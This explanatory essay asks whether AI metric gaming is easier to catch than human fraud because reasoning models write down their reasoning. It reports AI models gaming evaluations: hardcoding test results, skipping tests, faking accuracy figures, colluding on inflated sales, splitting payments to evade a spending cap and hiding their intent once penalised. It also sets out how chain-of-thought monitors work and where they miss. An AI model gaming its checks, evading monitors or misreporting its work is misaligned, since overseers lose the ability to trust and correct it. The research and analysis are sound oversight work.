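# Whether AI metric gaming is easier to catch than human misconduct because models write down their reasoning

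## The claim and the terms it needs

Metric gaming means raising a measured score without doing the thing the score stands for. People do it at work, and AI models do it in training and in use. At the bank Wells Fargo, thousands of employees under pressure to meet sales goals sold products under false pretenses or opened accounts without customers' consent. The U.S. Department of Justice's press release *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion* lists forged signatures among the methods. An employee who forged a signature didn't tell the customer, and the account counted toward the sales figures along with the legitimate ones.

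A coding model that OpenAI was training had to repair a small code repository until it passed its unit tests (short programs that check whether other code works). Before acting, the model wrote out its reasoning. It noted that the tests checked only one function and that a genuine solution would be hard, and it wrote that it could "fudge" the check. It then made the function return "true" whatever the input. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, published by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues in March 2025, includes excerpts from this reasoning.

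The pair suggests that models disclose their gaming more than people do, and that this disclosure makes them easier to catch. One part of this claim can be true without the other. A model might write down every exploit (a particular way of gaming a metric) in text that nobody reads, or the exploit might be so plain in the code that the notes add nothing. A model that disclosed very little might still be easier to catch than a bank employee, because software can log every command the model runs. “Disclose” is also too strong a word here, because the coding model wrote “fudge” in its working notes, which is different from reporting the trick to whoever set the task.

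The claim matters most to a firm that judges AI agents by outcomes. An agent is a model that carries out a task through a series of its own actions. In *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), AI agents ran six firms in a simulated coffee trade. When the two roasting firms received a revenue target, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proposed that they sell goods back and forth at inflated prices so that both could book the revenue. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every such proposal, but other models running the rival firm often accepted. An owner who checked only revenue would have thought the firm had a good quarter.

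Checking individual actions may not help such an owner much either. In one scenario of *EAIR* (2026), a study of risks from groups of AI agents in companies, agents could approve payments of up to $20 on their own, under a quarterly cap of $40. They broke the cap in 48 of 60 runs. In 47 of those, they did it through several agents' individually permitted payments, so a supervisor checking each payment separately would have found no violation.

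If the agents' written reasoning reveals what the figures and the single actions do not, reading it is an easy remedy for the firm, but the firm may not have access to it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), a brief from an industry body, does not recommend that developers publish their models' internal reasoning, because public exposure would push developers to tidy it up. A firm that rents an agent may therefore have to rely on the developer to read the reasoning.

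### Reasoning models and what training rewards

A language model produces text one small piece at a time. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out reasoning at length before it acts or answers. This written reasoning is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. On a coding task, the model alternates between writing reasoning and taking actions such as opening or editing a file.

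Developers train these models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to a high reward. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek did this with math and programming problems. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong answer 0, regardless of the steps in between. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed DeepSeek's paper for *Nature*, explains that the model might make 15 guesses at a problem, and only the correct ones earn a reward. If all 15 are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem.

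In programming tasks, "correct" usually means the tests pass. A function that always returns "true" can earn the same reward as a real fix, and if the model finds that shortcut more easily, training will reinforce it. Researchers call this reward hacking, which is metric gaming in which the metric is the model's training or task reward.

The same arrangement gives a reason to expect the trace to be candid. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out that this kind of training does not grade the trace directly. It shapes the trace only by rewarding answers that the trace helped produce. The trace can therefore contain things that would lose the model reward if they appeared in its outputs, such as an intention to misbehave.

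Kambhampati draws a more sceptical lesson from the same facts. Training rewards all the text leading to a correct answer, including tangents and dead ends, so he sees no reason to believe that the trace records how the model solved the problem. This is a serious objection for anyone who wants to understand the model's inner workings. But monitoring only requires the text to be a good guide to what the model does, and researchers can test this without settling what the text records.

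### Monitors, recall and precision

A reasoning monitor is a second model that reads the trace, alone or together with the actions, and flags misconduct. Baker and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model weaker at programming than the model it monitored, and gave it no special training. It received the task, the agent's reasoning and actions, and a page of instructions for checking whether “the student” had edited the tests, skipped them or hardcoded something to get past them. It then wrote a short report ending with a verdict of hacked or not hacked. A developer can use such a verdict to block the action, substitute a safer one or flag it for closer review.

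An action-only monitor does the same job without seeing the trace. Running both monitors on the same episodes shows how much the trace helps, and it helped a great deal in the main comparison by Baker and colleagues.

Recall and precision measure how well a monitor works. Recall is the share of exploits that the monitor flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are exploits. Suppose an agent games 100 of its 100,000 tasks, and the monitor flags 95 of those runs and 1% of the honest ones. Its recall is 95%, but its precision is only about 9% because it also flags 999 honest runs.

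- Recall is 95 / 100, or 95%.
- The false alarms number 999 (1% of 99,900), so precision is 95 / (95 + 999), or about 9%.

Ten out of eleven investigations would then find that the run was honest. If the agent had gamed 10,000 of the tasks, the same monitor would have caught 9,500 exploits and raised 900 false alarms, for a precision of about 91%. Precision depends on both the monitor and how common gaming is, so a firm whose agents rarely cheat should expect most alarms to be false even if its monitor is good.

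Computing recall requires a count of the exploits that went undetected. Researchers can often get this count for models by building a task with a known loophole and checking mechanically whether the model used it. Nobody has a comparable count for the employees of a bank, so "easier to catch" is hard to express as a direct comparison of two recall figures.

A trace can also mention an exploit that the model never carries out. To allow for this, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) instructs its grader model to record whether a trace never considers gaming the metric, considers it and decides against it, or considers it and goes ahead. A further label covers missing traces. A monitor that flagged every mention of cheating would penalize the model even when it decided against cheating, and these false alarms would lower the monitor's precision.

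### Legibility, faithfulness and monitorability

Suppose an overseer wants to know one particular thing about a model's behaviour, such as whether it gamed the tests. Baker and colleagues call this property *v* and the trace *z*. The trace is faithful with respect to *v* if it contains all the information relevant to predicting *v*. In statistical language, *z* is a sufficient statistic for *v*: once the overseer has the trace, knowing more about the model's internal computation would not improve the prediction. In symbols, with *h* standing for the rest of that computation,

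P(*v* | *z*, *h*) = P(*v* | *z*).

This is a narrower requirement than the usual one, that the trace represent the whole process behind an answer. Baker and colleagues think that probably only the model's full internal state could meet the usual requirement. That requirement is also hard to check because nobody has an independent record of the true process to compare with the trace.

A trace is legible to a given monitor if that monitor can extract the information in it. For example, a monitor that understands only English would fail on a trace written in French, even though nothing is missing from the trace, while a bilingual monitor would succeed. A similar problem arose in practice when DeepSeek's R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its output, which made the text hard to follow. The company added a reward for keeping to one language when it trained the successor, R1.

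Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict *v* from what it sees, and it is what the overseer ultimately wants. It can fail because the information is absent, which is a failure of faithfulness, or because the monitor cannot read it, which is a failure of legibility. If a monitor predicts *v* accurately from the trace, the trace is faithful about *v* and legible to that monitor. If another monitor fails on the same trace, it could not read information that was there. If every monitor fails, the information may be missing, or it may be present in a form that nobody has learned to decode.

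Perfect monitorability does not require complete faithfulness in the broad sense. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that multiplies two long numbers without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. A monitor that knows basic multiplication can follow the trace without that step. The OpenAI team therefore cares about faithfulness only to the extent that it affects monitorability.

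Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, score traces from 0 to 4 on each of two measures. Legibility is how readable the trace is to the person who set the task, and coverage is whether it contains all the reasoning that person would need to reach the same output. A trace in the wrong language scores 0 for legibility but can still score 4 for coverage. Five reasoning models from 2025 averaged above 97% of the maximum for legibility and above 95% for coverage. The traces came from difficult exam-style problems that the models had answered correctly, so the figures only cover cases where a model had no reason to leave anything out. Emmons and colleagues say the scores cannot replace tests against models that try to evade a monitor.

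### Open, unmentioned and hidden gaming

The opening examples paired a silent employee with a candid model, but people and models both game metrics in more than one way. Some gaming is open. For example, Wells Fargo employees encouraged customers to take accounts they didn't want or need, but the customers at least knew the accounts existed. A model games a metric openly when its trace states the exploit. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that models often write “Let's hack”.

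Other open traces are less helpful to a monitor. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks with shortcuts available. In 72% of the episodes where a model took a shortcut, the trace contained an explicit rationale. Many of these rationales described the exploit as ordinary problem-solving. One DeepSeek model had to train a small classifier and report its accuracy. It read the script that would check its submission, saw that the script never loaded the classifier, and submitted invented accuracy figures with an empty file. Its trace described this as “prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints”. The trace contains the information a monitor needs, but the monitor has to recognise the cheating because the model never calls it that.

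In the remaining 28% of episodes, the model carried out the exploit without mentioning it in the trace. The human counterpart is the employee who opens the account and tells no one.

Active hiding goes further by giving the observer a reason to believe something false. Some Wells Fargo employees changed customers' contact details so that the customers would not learn of the accounts or receive the bank's satisfaction surveys. For models, Baker and colleagues call a trace obfuscating if it actively encourages the monitor to believe the wrong value of *v*. They imagine a model that rates Sally the better candidate but recommends Tim because it is biased against hiring women, while its trace gives an innocent reason. Such a trace could still be faithful if it encoded the true reason, for instance in the first letters of successive lines. OpenAI has seen obfuscation in practice, finding that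 penalising a model for incriminating reasoning can teach it to hide its intent.

Whether gaming counts as open depends on who is looking. Senior managers in the Wells Fargo division knew as early as 2002 about the practices, which people inside the bank called "gaming", but customers did not. Likewise, a developer's monitor may have access to a model's trace that the client who receives the finished code cannot see.

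An unmentioned exploit can also be hard to tell from a hidden one. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) sorts reward hacking into explicit cases, where the trace states the exploit, and implicit cases, where a plausible trace conceals it, without separating hidden exploits from unmentioned ones. This may be the only workable division for a monitor with a single trace, because an innocent-looking trace reads the same whether the model had no need to spell out the exploit or had learned to avoid doing so. Human concealment tends to leave more evidence. An employee who wants to hide a false account has to do something extra, such as altering a telephone number, and an investigator can find the alteration. A model can hide an exploit by writing different words in the same trace.

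## How employees hide gaming and how they are caught

An employee can plan to game a target without leaving any record. A bank teller can decide to open an account that no customer asked for, and an auditor has nothing to find until the teller opens it. Opening the account creates evidence, because the false account has to fit with records that other people keep and check.

Employees therefore often hide fraud by falsifying records. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, surveys its members about frauds that people commit against the organizations they work for. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Perpetrators created false physical documents in 39% of cases and altered genuine ones in 33%. They created false electronic files in 28% of cases and altered genuine ones in 28%. These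 figures overlap considerably because many perpetrators used several methods. Some also destroyed or withheld documents, or entered invented transactions in the accounts. Only 11% of the frauds involved no concealment.

Perpetrators also have to keep coworkers from exposing the scheme. Some recruit them, and 49% of the cases involved two or more people acting together. Others pay for their silence. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) gives the example of Bernard Madoff, who paid his employees lavishly to keep quiet about his investment fraud. It also describes how the Japanese company Olympus hid a $730 million loss for 20 years, partly through bad acquisitions that cost $300 million.

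An employee who is questioned needs an innocent explanation that fits the facts. In *Rotten Apples*, a study of teachers who tampered with pupils' tests, Jacob and Levitt (2003) found many classrooms where almost every pupil had finished the test with a long run of the same letter. The teachers had probably filled in the blanks or told the pupils to do so. But a teacher could reply that he had advised the class well before the test to answer "C" whenever they ran out of time, which is sensible when there is no penalty for guessing. Jacob and Levitt left this practice out of their count, partly because it was hard to prove.

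### Who notices

The typical fraud in the ACFE survey lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. A third were detected within six months, while 5% lasted more than five years. Frauds by ordinary employees lasted a median of 8 months, compared with 23 months for those by owners and executives.

Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as the next most common method, internal audit. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, and about a third came from outsiders such as customers and suppliers. The median duration was 12 months whether one person, two people or a larger group took part. ACFE suggests that people working together can get around controls more easily, which may offset the greater risk that one of them talks.

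In 84% of the survey's cases, the perpetrator also showed at least one behavior that investigators regard as a "red flag", most often living beyond their means (39%) or financial difficulties (29%). These figures are of limited use for catching people because the survey did not cover honest employees, many of whom also have money trouble. It therefore can't show what share of employees with these signs are guilty. The examiners also answered after they knew who was guilty, which may have made ordinary behavior, such as buying a new car, seem more suspicious.

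All these figures describe detected frauds, so the 12-month median is weak evidence of how long undetected frauds last. ACFE accepted only cases in which the investigation was complete and the examiner was reasonably sure who committed the fraud, and it asked each examiner for the largest case of the period.

Most of the cases also differ from metric gaming. Theft or misuse of the employer's assets was involved in 90% of them, and someone who sends false invoices isn't trying to meet a target. Financial statement fraud, in which someone misstates the organization's results, is more similar. It made up only 6% of cases but lasted a median of 24 months, twice as long as fraud in general. Its perpetrators were also more likely to have faced excessive pressure to perform from inside the organization (16%, compared with 5% across all cases). People who falsify results may be harder to catch than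 people who steal, though part of the difference in duration may be due to the seniority of those who can alter a company's accounts.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied this kind of case more closely in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* They examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, nearly all of which were settled without an admission of wrongdoing. For each case, they went through about 800 news articles to find out who first set the exposure in motion. Their answer sometimes differed from the press's. For the energy company Enron, they named the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee widely known as the whistleblower.

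Employees exposed 17% of these frauds, the media and industry regulators 13% each, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, 7%. Dyck and colleagues explain the employees' share by how easily they can find things out. Employees come across the relevant facts in their ordinary work, whereas a lawyer or a securities regulator has to search for them from outside.

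Employees who expose fraud risk retaliation. In 45% of the cases that employees exposed, the whistleblower stayed anonymous. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the employer allegedly fired the whistleblower, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. A financial reward can outweigh this risk. When a company defrauds the US government, a whistleblower may receive between 15% and 30% of what the government recovers, and such claims are especially likely in healthcare. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds but only 14% of those in other industries. The difference suggests that many employees in other industries know about a fraud and don't report it.

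### What share of fraud comes to light

A study of exposed frauds cannot give recall, because the undetected ones are missing from it. Dividing the share of firms caught committing fraud by recall would give the share that actually commits it:

P(fraud) = P(fraud and caught) / P(caught | fraud).

Only the numerator on the right is observable. To estimate the denominator, Dyck and colleagues used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron. Andersen audited about a fifth of large American public companies in 2001. After the Enron scandal broke that autumn, these companies all had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to look for problems Andersen might have missed. Journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) also began searching Andersen's clients for similar fraud.

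The study compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. It counted only misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. The companies had started the misconduct before they could have known about the extra scrutiny, so it could not have deterred them.

Two assumptions turn the comparison into an estimate of recall. One is that Andersen's clients were no more fraudulent than other companies to begin with. The other is that the extra scrutiny exposed all the fraud among them. If both hold, the share of former Andersen clients caught shows how common fraud really was in either group, and

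P(caught | fraud) = share of other companies caught / share of former Andersen clients caught.

If, say, 1% of ordinary companies and 3% of former Andersen clients had a fraud exposed, ordinary scrutiny would be finding one fraud in three.

Dyck and colleagues checked the first assumption, which may look doubtful after Enron, against eight measures of misconduct or suspicious accounting for 1998 to 2000. They found no sign that Andersen's clients were worse than other companies on any of them. From 2004 to 2006, when the special attention had faded, the two groups had similar rates of exposed misconduct. This counts against the idea that Andersen's clients were more prone to fraud. It also suggests that the scrutiny exposed cases that would otherwise have stayed hidden. If it had only sped up their discovery, Andersen's former clients should have had fewer cases left to find later.

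The second assumption is almost certainly too strong, so the estimate is an upper bound on the share of fraud that comes to light. If the new auditors and journalists found only 80% of the fraud at Andersen's former clients, an apparent recall of 33% would really be about 26%.

The ratio was 0.29 for securities fraud that auditors exposed, 0.34 for accounting restatements, 0.47 for securities fraud in general and 0.52 for cases that led to SEC enforcement releases. Dyck and colleagues trust the first two most, because a new auditor is well placed to find false accounts but unlikely to discover frauds such as price fixing. Pooling those two gives their best estimate of 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45), which means that about one corporate fraud in three is detected.

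That figure is uncertain. The auditor-exposed group included only 21 frauds, so much of the statistical weight comes from 168 restatements, which are corrections to published accounts and need not involve intent to deceive. A nervous new auditor might also have insisted on corrections that an ordinary auditor would have let pass, which would make ordinary detection look worse than it was. The estimate also concerns large companies two decades ago. Still, even the highest of the four detection rates leaves nearly half of the misconduct undiscovered.

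### Altered answer sheets in Chicago

Teachers who change their pupils' answers are gaming a metric in the strict sense, because the score rises but the pupils know no more. Jacob and Levitt had the question-by-question answers of Chicago pupils in grades three to seven from 1993 to 2000. The stakes rose in 1996, when the district began to put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached national norms in reading. It also stopped promoting pupils in certain grades who scored below a minimum. School staff had an easy opportunity to change answers because they routinely "cleaned" the answer sheets after each test, erasing stray marks and darkening faint answers.

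Tampering with test answers leaves two kinds of evidence. Scores jump in the year of the cheating and fall back the next, because the pupils never learned the material. The answers may also form odd patterns, such as a whole row of pupils giving identical answers to the same block of questions, or a class getting the hard questions right and the easy ones wrong.

Suspicious answers and wild swings in scores can each have an honest cause, such as an excellent teacher or a class that spent months on fractions. But among ordinary classrooms, the two are nearly unrelated. When Jacob and Levitt ranked classrooms by how suspicious their answers were, the share with wild swings in scores barely changed across most of the ranking, then rose sharply among the most suspicious classrooms. They extended the nearly flat part of the trend to those classrooms and counted the excess above it as cheating.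 By this method, serious cheating took place in at least 4% to 5% of classrooms each year.

Cheating also responded to incentives. On any single test, about 1.1% of classrooms met the strictest definition of cheating. In classrooms one standard deviation below average, the probation policy raised the likelihood of cheating by 0.43 percentage points, and the end of automatic promotion raised it by roughly 0.65. There was no significant change in classrooms well above average, where neither policy posed much of a threat.

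Unlike the ACFE survey, this study provides some evidence about recall, because Jacob and Levitt altered real answer strings themselves and checked whether their method detected the changes. When they corrected three consecutive answers for a quarter of a class, it detected the change only 4% of the time. Correcting six answers for half the class raised this to a little under 60%, or to 34% if they scattered the changes across the test. The method reliably caught only extreme cases, such as six corrected answers for every pupil. False positives were rare, however. The method flagged 2% of simulated good teachers who had raised their classes' results by six questions for half the pupils.

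The district then let Jacob and Levitt test the method on live cases. Trained staff from outside the schools retested 117 classrooms a few weeks after the spring 2002 exam (Jacob and Levitt 2002, *Catching Cheating Teachers*). The classrooms that looked most like cheaters lost 16.2 points in reading on the retest, more than the roughly 15 points a typical pupil gains in a year. Randomly chosen classrooms lost 2.3 points, a figure that combines reading and math results. Classrooms with large gains but normal-looking answers improved slightly in reading, so the method could distinguish good teaching from tampering. The district opened investigations into 29 classrooms.

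Before this, the Chicago school district retested about 100 classrooms a year, yet Jacob and Levitt knew of only one case in the previous decade that had led to disciplinary action for cheating on this exam. They estimated that roughly 200 classrooms cheated every year. Some schools may have dealt with cheating quietly, but Chicago probably caught far less than a third of it.

Tips also seem to have identified people the statistics missed. Anonymous informants had named four classrooms, none of which would have met the statistical cutoff for suspicion. The four classrooms' reading scores fell by 6.8 points on the retest, more than those of the random group. Four classrooms are too few to prove much, but a colleague may well notice tampering too slight or too careful to show up in the answers.

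Most of the Chicago cases looked like the work of individual teachers, though in at least two schools the evidence pointed to administrators. But *Bad Apples or Bad Orchards?*, an organizational study of cheating by educators, finds that large outbreaks tend to occur when school and district leaders coordinate the cheating among their staff. This removes one of the main ways of catching it, because the supervisor a worried colleague would normally tell is already involved.

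### False accounts at Wells Fargo

At Wells Fargo, supervisors mostly ignored the gaming. The bank wanted each customer to hold as many of its products as possible, and it reported the average number per customer to investors as a sign of success. To meet their sales goals, some branch employees opened accounts without customers' permission. Some also moved customers' money into these accounts, which made them look as if the customers were using them. This practice was known inside the bank as "simulated funding".

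According to the Department of Justice's 2020 settlement announcement, leaders of the division played the problem down to the bank's senior management and board, presenting it as misconduct by individuals rather than a result of the sales model. This explanation made the division look innocent, and the steady dismissal of offending employees made it more believable.

The public learned of the pressure on branch staff largely through the *Los Angeles Times*'s reporting in 2013. The city attorney of Los Angeles sued the bank in 2015. In September 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million to the city and federal regulators, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that employees had opened more than two million deposit and credit card accounts that customers may not have authorized. By then, managers in the division had known about the gaming for about 14 years, compared with 12 months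 for the typical fraud in the ACFE survey. The bank had less reason to look for false accounts than for theft, because theft shows up as a loss, while the false accounts made its figures look better.

### When people put it in writing

Employees sometimes tell others what they intend to do. The best-known example is the rigging of LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, which for decades helped set the interest on loans and financial contracts around the world. Each day a panel of large banks reported the rate they thought they could borrow at from other banks, and LIBOR was a trimmed average of their answers. A small change in the average could earn a trader a lot of money, so traders asked the colleagues who submitted their bank's figure to move it up or down.

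Barclays traders often put their requests for favourable Libor submissions in writing. The Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, fined the bank £59.5 million in June 2012. Its penalty notice listed at least 173 requests about the US dollar rate alone between 2005 and 2009. In one exchange, a trader asked for low figures and promised coffee in return, and the submitter answered, "Done…for you big boy". Another trader, who planned to move the equivalent euro rate, wrote to a counterpart at a different bank telling him to keep the plan secret.

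The traders wrote these messages because they had to tell the LIBOR submitters which way to move the figure, whereas a teller can open a false account alone. This kind of written evidence is therefore most likely where gaming requires several people and they don't expect anyone else to read what they write.

For years they were right about that. The requests continued from 2005 to 2009, and the regulator found that Barclays had no specific controls over its LIBOR submissions until December 2009. Outsiders grew suspicious because the rates published in 2008 looked too low for banks in a financial crisis. When investigators went through the banks' records, they found messages that proved what the traders had intended, which the rates alone could not. The written record made the misconduct much easier to prove, but it did little to expose it while nobody was reading it.

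US rules require securities firms to keep their employees' business messages so that supervisors and the SEC can inspect them. Many employees had these conversations on channels their firms did not keep records of. In December 2021 the SEC fined J.P. Morgan Securities $125 million after the firm admitted that staff had routinely discussed business by text message, WhatsApp and personal email from at least 2018 to 2020. Managing directors and the supervisors who were supposed to enforce the rule also used these channels. In September 2022 the SEC fined 16 Wall Street firms a combined total of more than $1.1 billion for similar failures, and by late 2024 total penalties had passed $2 billion across more than 100 firms.

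These cases show that a monitored channel can miss a large part of what people say, but they are weaker evidence that monitoring teaches people to hide misconduct, as training can teach a model to do. The SEC penalized the firms for failing to keep and supervise records, and did not have to show that the missing messages concealed any fraud. Many employees probably used WhatsApp because their clients did. Whatever the motive, a message that the firm never kept cannot serve as evidence. According to the SEC's J.P. Morgan order, the firm had answered subpoenas in several earlier SEC investigations without searching its employees' personal devices, and so had left out relevant messages.

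## What a monitor gains by reading a model's reasoning

A developer can store every reasoning trace and have a monitor read it during training, whereas a bank may have no record of what its staff write on WhatsApp. Baker and colleagues used GPT-4o to monitor what was then OpenAI's most advanced model as it learned to program. When the monitor revealed a flawed task, the team could fix it before the run ended.

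The model being trained had to add features to small code repositories and earned a reward when all the unit tests passed. It found two exploits that worked on almost any task. One used a bug in the training setup that let the model's code end the program before all the tests had run. The other raised a signal that makes testing software skip a test. Training rewarded both exploits, so they soon spread to nearly every task. Each time the team noticed one, it fixed the underlying bug, and the exploit quickly became rare.

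The team could measure recall on these two exploits because both leave a recognisable string of text in the code. Once it knew the strings, it could search the whole training run for them and use the matches as the true count.

Baker and colleagues then compared two GPT-4o monitors with the same instructions, one that saw only the model's actions and one that also saw its reasoning. They also tried a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, as a monitor with access to both the actions and the reasoning.

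| Monitor | Recall, early exit | Recall, skipped tests | Recall, both exploits | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, without the trace | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| GPT-4o, with the trace | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |
| GPT-4o-mini, with the trace | 17% | 6% | 12% | 83% |

GPT-4o missed two in five exploits when it monitored only the model's actions, but one in twenty when it could also read the model's reasoning. The action-only monitor caught almost nothing that the reasoning monitor missed.

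The trace helped most with the early exit, likely in part because legitimate programs also contain exit commands, so the line of code can look harmless. The trace is harder to misread. In one example, the model wrote that a full solution would be hard and that exiting would end the tests without an error, then added, "This is unnatural but tests might pass".

The precision figures are less reliable because the monitors looked for any kind of cheating, whereas the text search counted only two exploits. If a monitor correctly flagged a model for copying expected answers out of a test file, that would count as a false alarm. Both monitors were therefore probably more precise than the table shows.

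The small gap between 77% and 81% also hides a larger difference in the number of unconfirmed flags. For every 100 cases of the two exploits:

- with the trace, GPT-4o raised about 123 flags (95 / 0.77), of which 28 were unconfirmed;
- without it, GPT-4o raised about 74 flags (60 / 0.81), of which 14 were unconfirmed.

The monitor raised twice as many unconfirmed flags when it read the reasoning trace. Baker and colleagues reviewed flagged runs by hand and found that some of these flags pointed to real exploits of other kinds, but they do not report how many.

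They show two cases in which the reasoning monitor, GPT-4o, detected the exploit but did not flag it. In one, the model had ended the tests early but had also written some working code, and the monitor concluded that the work was correct. In the other, the monitor treated the skipped tests as covering only optional features. The monitor had the information it needed both times. The team had used the first instructions it tried, so stricter wording or a majority vote among several monitors might have caught these cases.

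How well monitoring works depends heavily on the choice of monitor. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, had a recall of 12% and often failed to give a verdict. Baker and colleagues suspect that it struggled with long instructions but may have been able to recognise the exploits.

### Exploits without a text search

The 95% figure covers two simple exploits that the team already knew about when it calculated recall. A developer that can find an exploit by searching for a string hardly needs a monitor for it. A monitor is more useful for exploits that nobody has thought to search for, and there is no recall figure for those.

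People might soon have found the two common exploits without the monitor. The researchers spotted the early exit at the same time as the monitor. The monitor found the skipped tests first, but Baker and colleagues think people would probably have noticed them soon after, because the exploit was so widespread.

The monitor also flagged rarer exploits that depended on a weakness in one task. Where the tests checked very little, the model sometimes wrote empty placeholder functions. It altered software libraries that the tests relied on. On one task, it found a compiled copy of the reference solution that someone had left by mistake and converted it back into readable code. On another, it built a fake version of pandas, a data analysis library, and replaced 19 other files with placeholders until the tests passed.

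GPT-4o caught all of these with one general set of instructions, which is impressive because nobody could have listed them in advance. Baker and colleagues also report finding few exploits in programming tasks that the monitor had not flagged. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a team that uses a monitor to choose which runs to inspect will mostly see the exploits that the monitor can find.

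Some exploits also need no planning. When another model grades the answers, training can teach a model to use certain phrases or formatting that earn a higher score, without the model reasoning about them in its trace. Baker and colleagues found their monitors less effective against these tricks. They consider such tricks less serious than faulty code, but they could not say whether every important exploit would appear in the reasoning.

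### Catches and false alarms

A developer also has to investigate the flags. Suppose an agent completes 10,000 runs and games 2% of them. That makes 200 gamed runs and 9,800 honest ones. Suppose too that either monitor wrongly flags 1% of the honest runs, which produces 98 false alarms. With the recall figures that Baker and colleagues measured, the results would be:

| | Exploits caught | Exploits missed | False alarms | Precision |
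|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the trace (95% recall) | 190 | 10 | 98 | 66% |
| Without the trace (60% recall) | 120 | 80 | 98 | 55% |

The developer would have 70 more flags to investigate, all of them real exploits. Missed exploits would fall from 80 to 10.

The equal false-alarm rates are an assumption, and the unconfirmed flags in the training run give some reason to doubt it. If reading the trace doubled the false alarms to 196, precision would drop to 49%, and the developer would investigate 98 more honest runs to catch 70 more exploits. That could still be worthwhile during training, when a missed exploit earns a reward and becomes more common, but it would be less so for a firm that must pay a specialist to examine each flag and loses little when an exploit gets through.

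### A wider set of tests

Two exploits in one training run are weak evidence about other models or other kinds of misconduct. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) is much broader, with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. The three kinds of evaluation differ in how the researchers establish what the monitor should find.

**Intervention evaluations** change one thing about a task, for example by adding a hint to a question. Researchers run the model many times with and without the hint. If the hint changes the answers, the monitor should be able to find signs of its influence in the trace. This tests whether a monitor can tell why a model behaved as it did, which is often the difficult part of judging an employee too.

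**Process evaluations** use problems that can be solved in only a few ways, such as a mathematics problem that requires certain theorems. Experts list these ways in advance, and the monitor has to identify the steps that the model took.

**Outcome-property evaluations** test whether a monitor can use a model's reasoning or actions to predict something researchers can check in its output. In a coding task, for example, researchers may have a reliable way to tell whether the model gamed the tests, which the monitor then has to predict. The comparison by Baker and colleagues takes the same approach.

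Only some of the evaluations concern cheating. Others test for bias or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and some use ordinary tasks with no misbehavior. A high average therefore doesn't guarantee that a monitor will catch metric gaming. Results also varied by evaluation. OpenAI's models were generally easy to monitor, but their monitorability scores were very low on Scruples, a sycophancy test.

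The main score is called g-mean². *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), a study of how monitorability develops during training, defines it as the product of two rates:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate.

The true positive rate is another name for recall. The true negative rate is the share of honest runs that the monitor does not flag. In the 10,000-run example, the monitor with the trace would score 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.94, and the one without it would score 0.60 × 0.99, or about 0.59.

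Multiplying the rates prevents a monitor from scoring well through a crude strategy. A monitor that flags every run has perfect recall but a true negative rate of 0, so it scores 0. A monitor that never flags anything also scores 0, and one that flags runs at random scores at most 0.25.

The g-mean² score doesn't depend on how common the misconduct is. Researchers can therefore use it to compare models that misbehave at different rates, but a firm can't use it to estimate how many of its alarms will be false. The monitor with the trace has a precision of 66% in this example, but it would still score 0.94 if gaming were so rare that most of its alarms were false.

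Process evaluations don't always use the full formula. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), which reuses six of OpenAI's evaluations, reports only recall for them, so scores from different kinds of evaluation aren't always comparable, even when they appear side by side.

Intervention evaluations have a further complication, because a model may give the hinted answer without having used the hint. The researchers first have to estimate how much difference the hint made:

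effect = *p*₁ − *p*₀,

where *p*₁ is the share of runs with the hint that produce the hinted answer, and *p*₀ is the share of runs without it that do. If the model gives that answer in 12 of 30 runs with the hint and in 3 of 30 without it, the effect is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. About nine of the 12 answers would then be due to the hint. The model would probably have given the other three anyway, so the monitor should not lose marks for finding no trace of the hint in them.

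With so few runs, chance can easily look like an effect. Guan and colleagues point out that even if the hint does nothing, about half of the estimates of its effect will be above zero. Their original method included every problem with an estimate above zero, so it could penalize the monitor for failing to explain an influence that never existed.

The revised method, released in April 2026, splits the runs for each problem into two groups. It uses 60% of them to decide whether the effect is large enough to be convincing and calculates the score from the rest. A lucky result in the first group can still get a problem included, but it can't inflate the score, which comes from different runs.

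### Reasoning length, training and model size

OpenAI found that in almost every setting, a monitor that read the model's reasoning did substantially better than one that saw only its actions and outputs. The finding covers OpenAI's own models and a few from other developers, so it is much stronger evidence than the original result, which involved two exploits.

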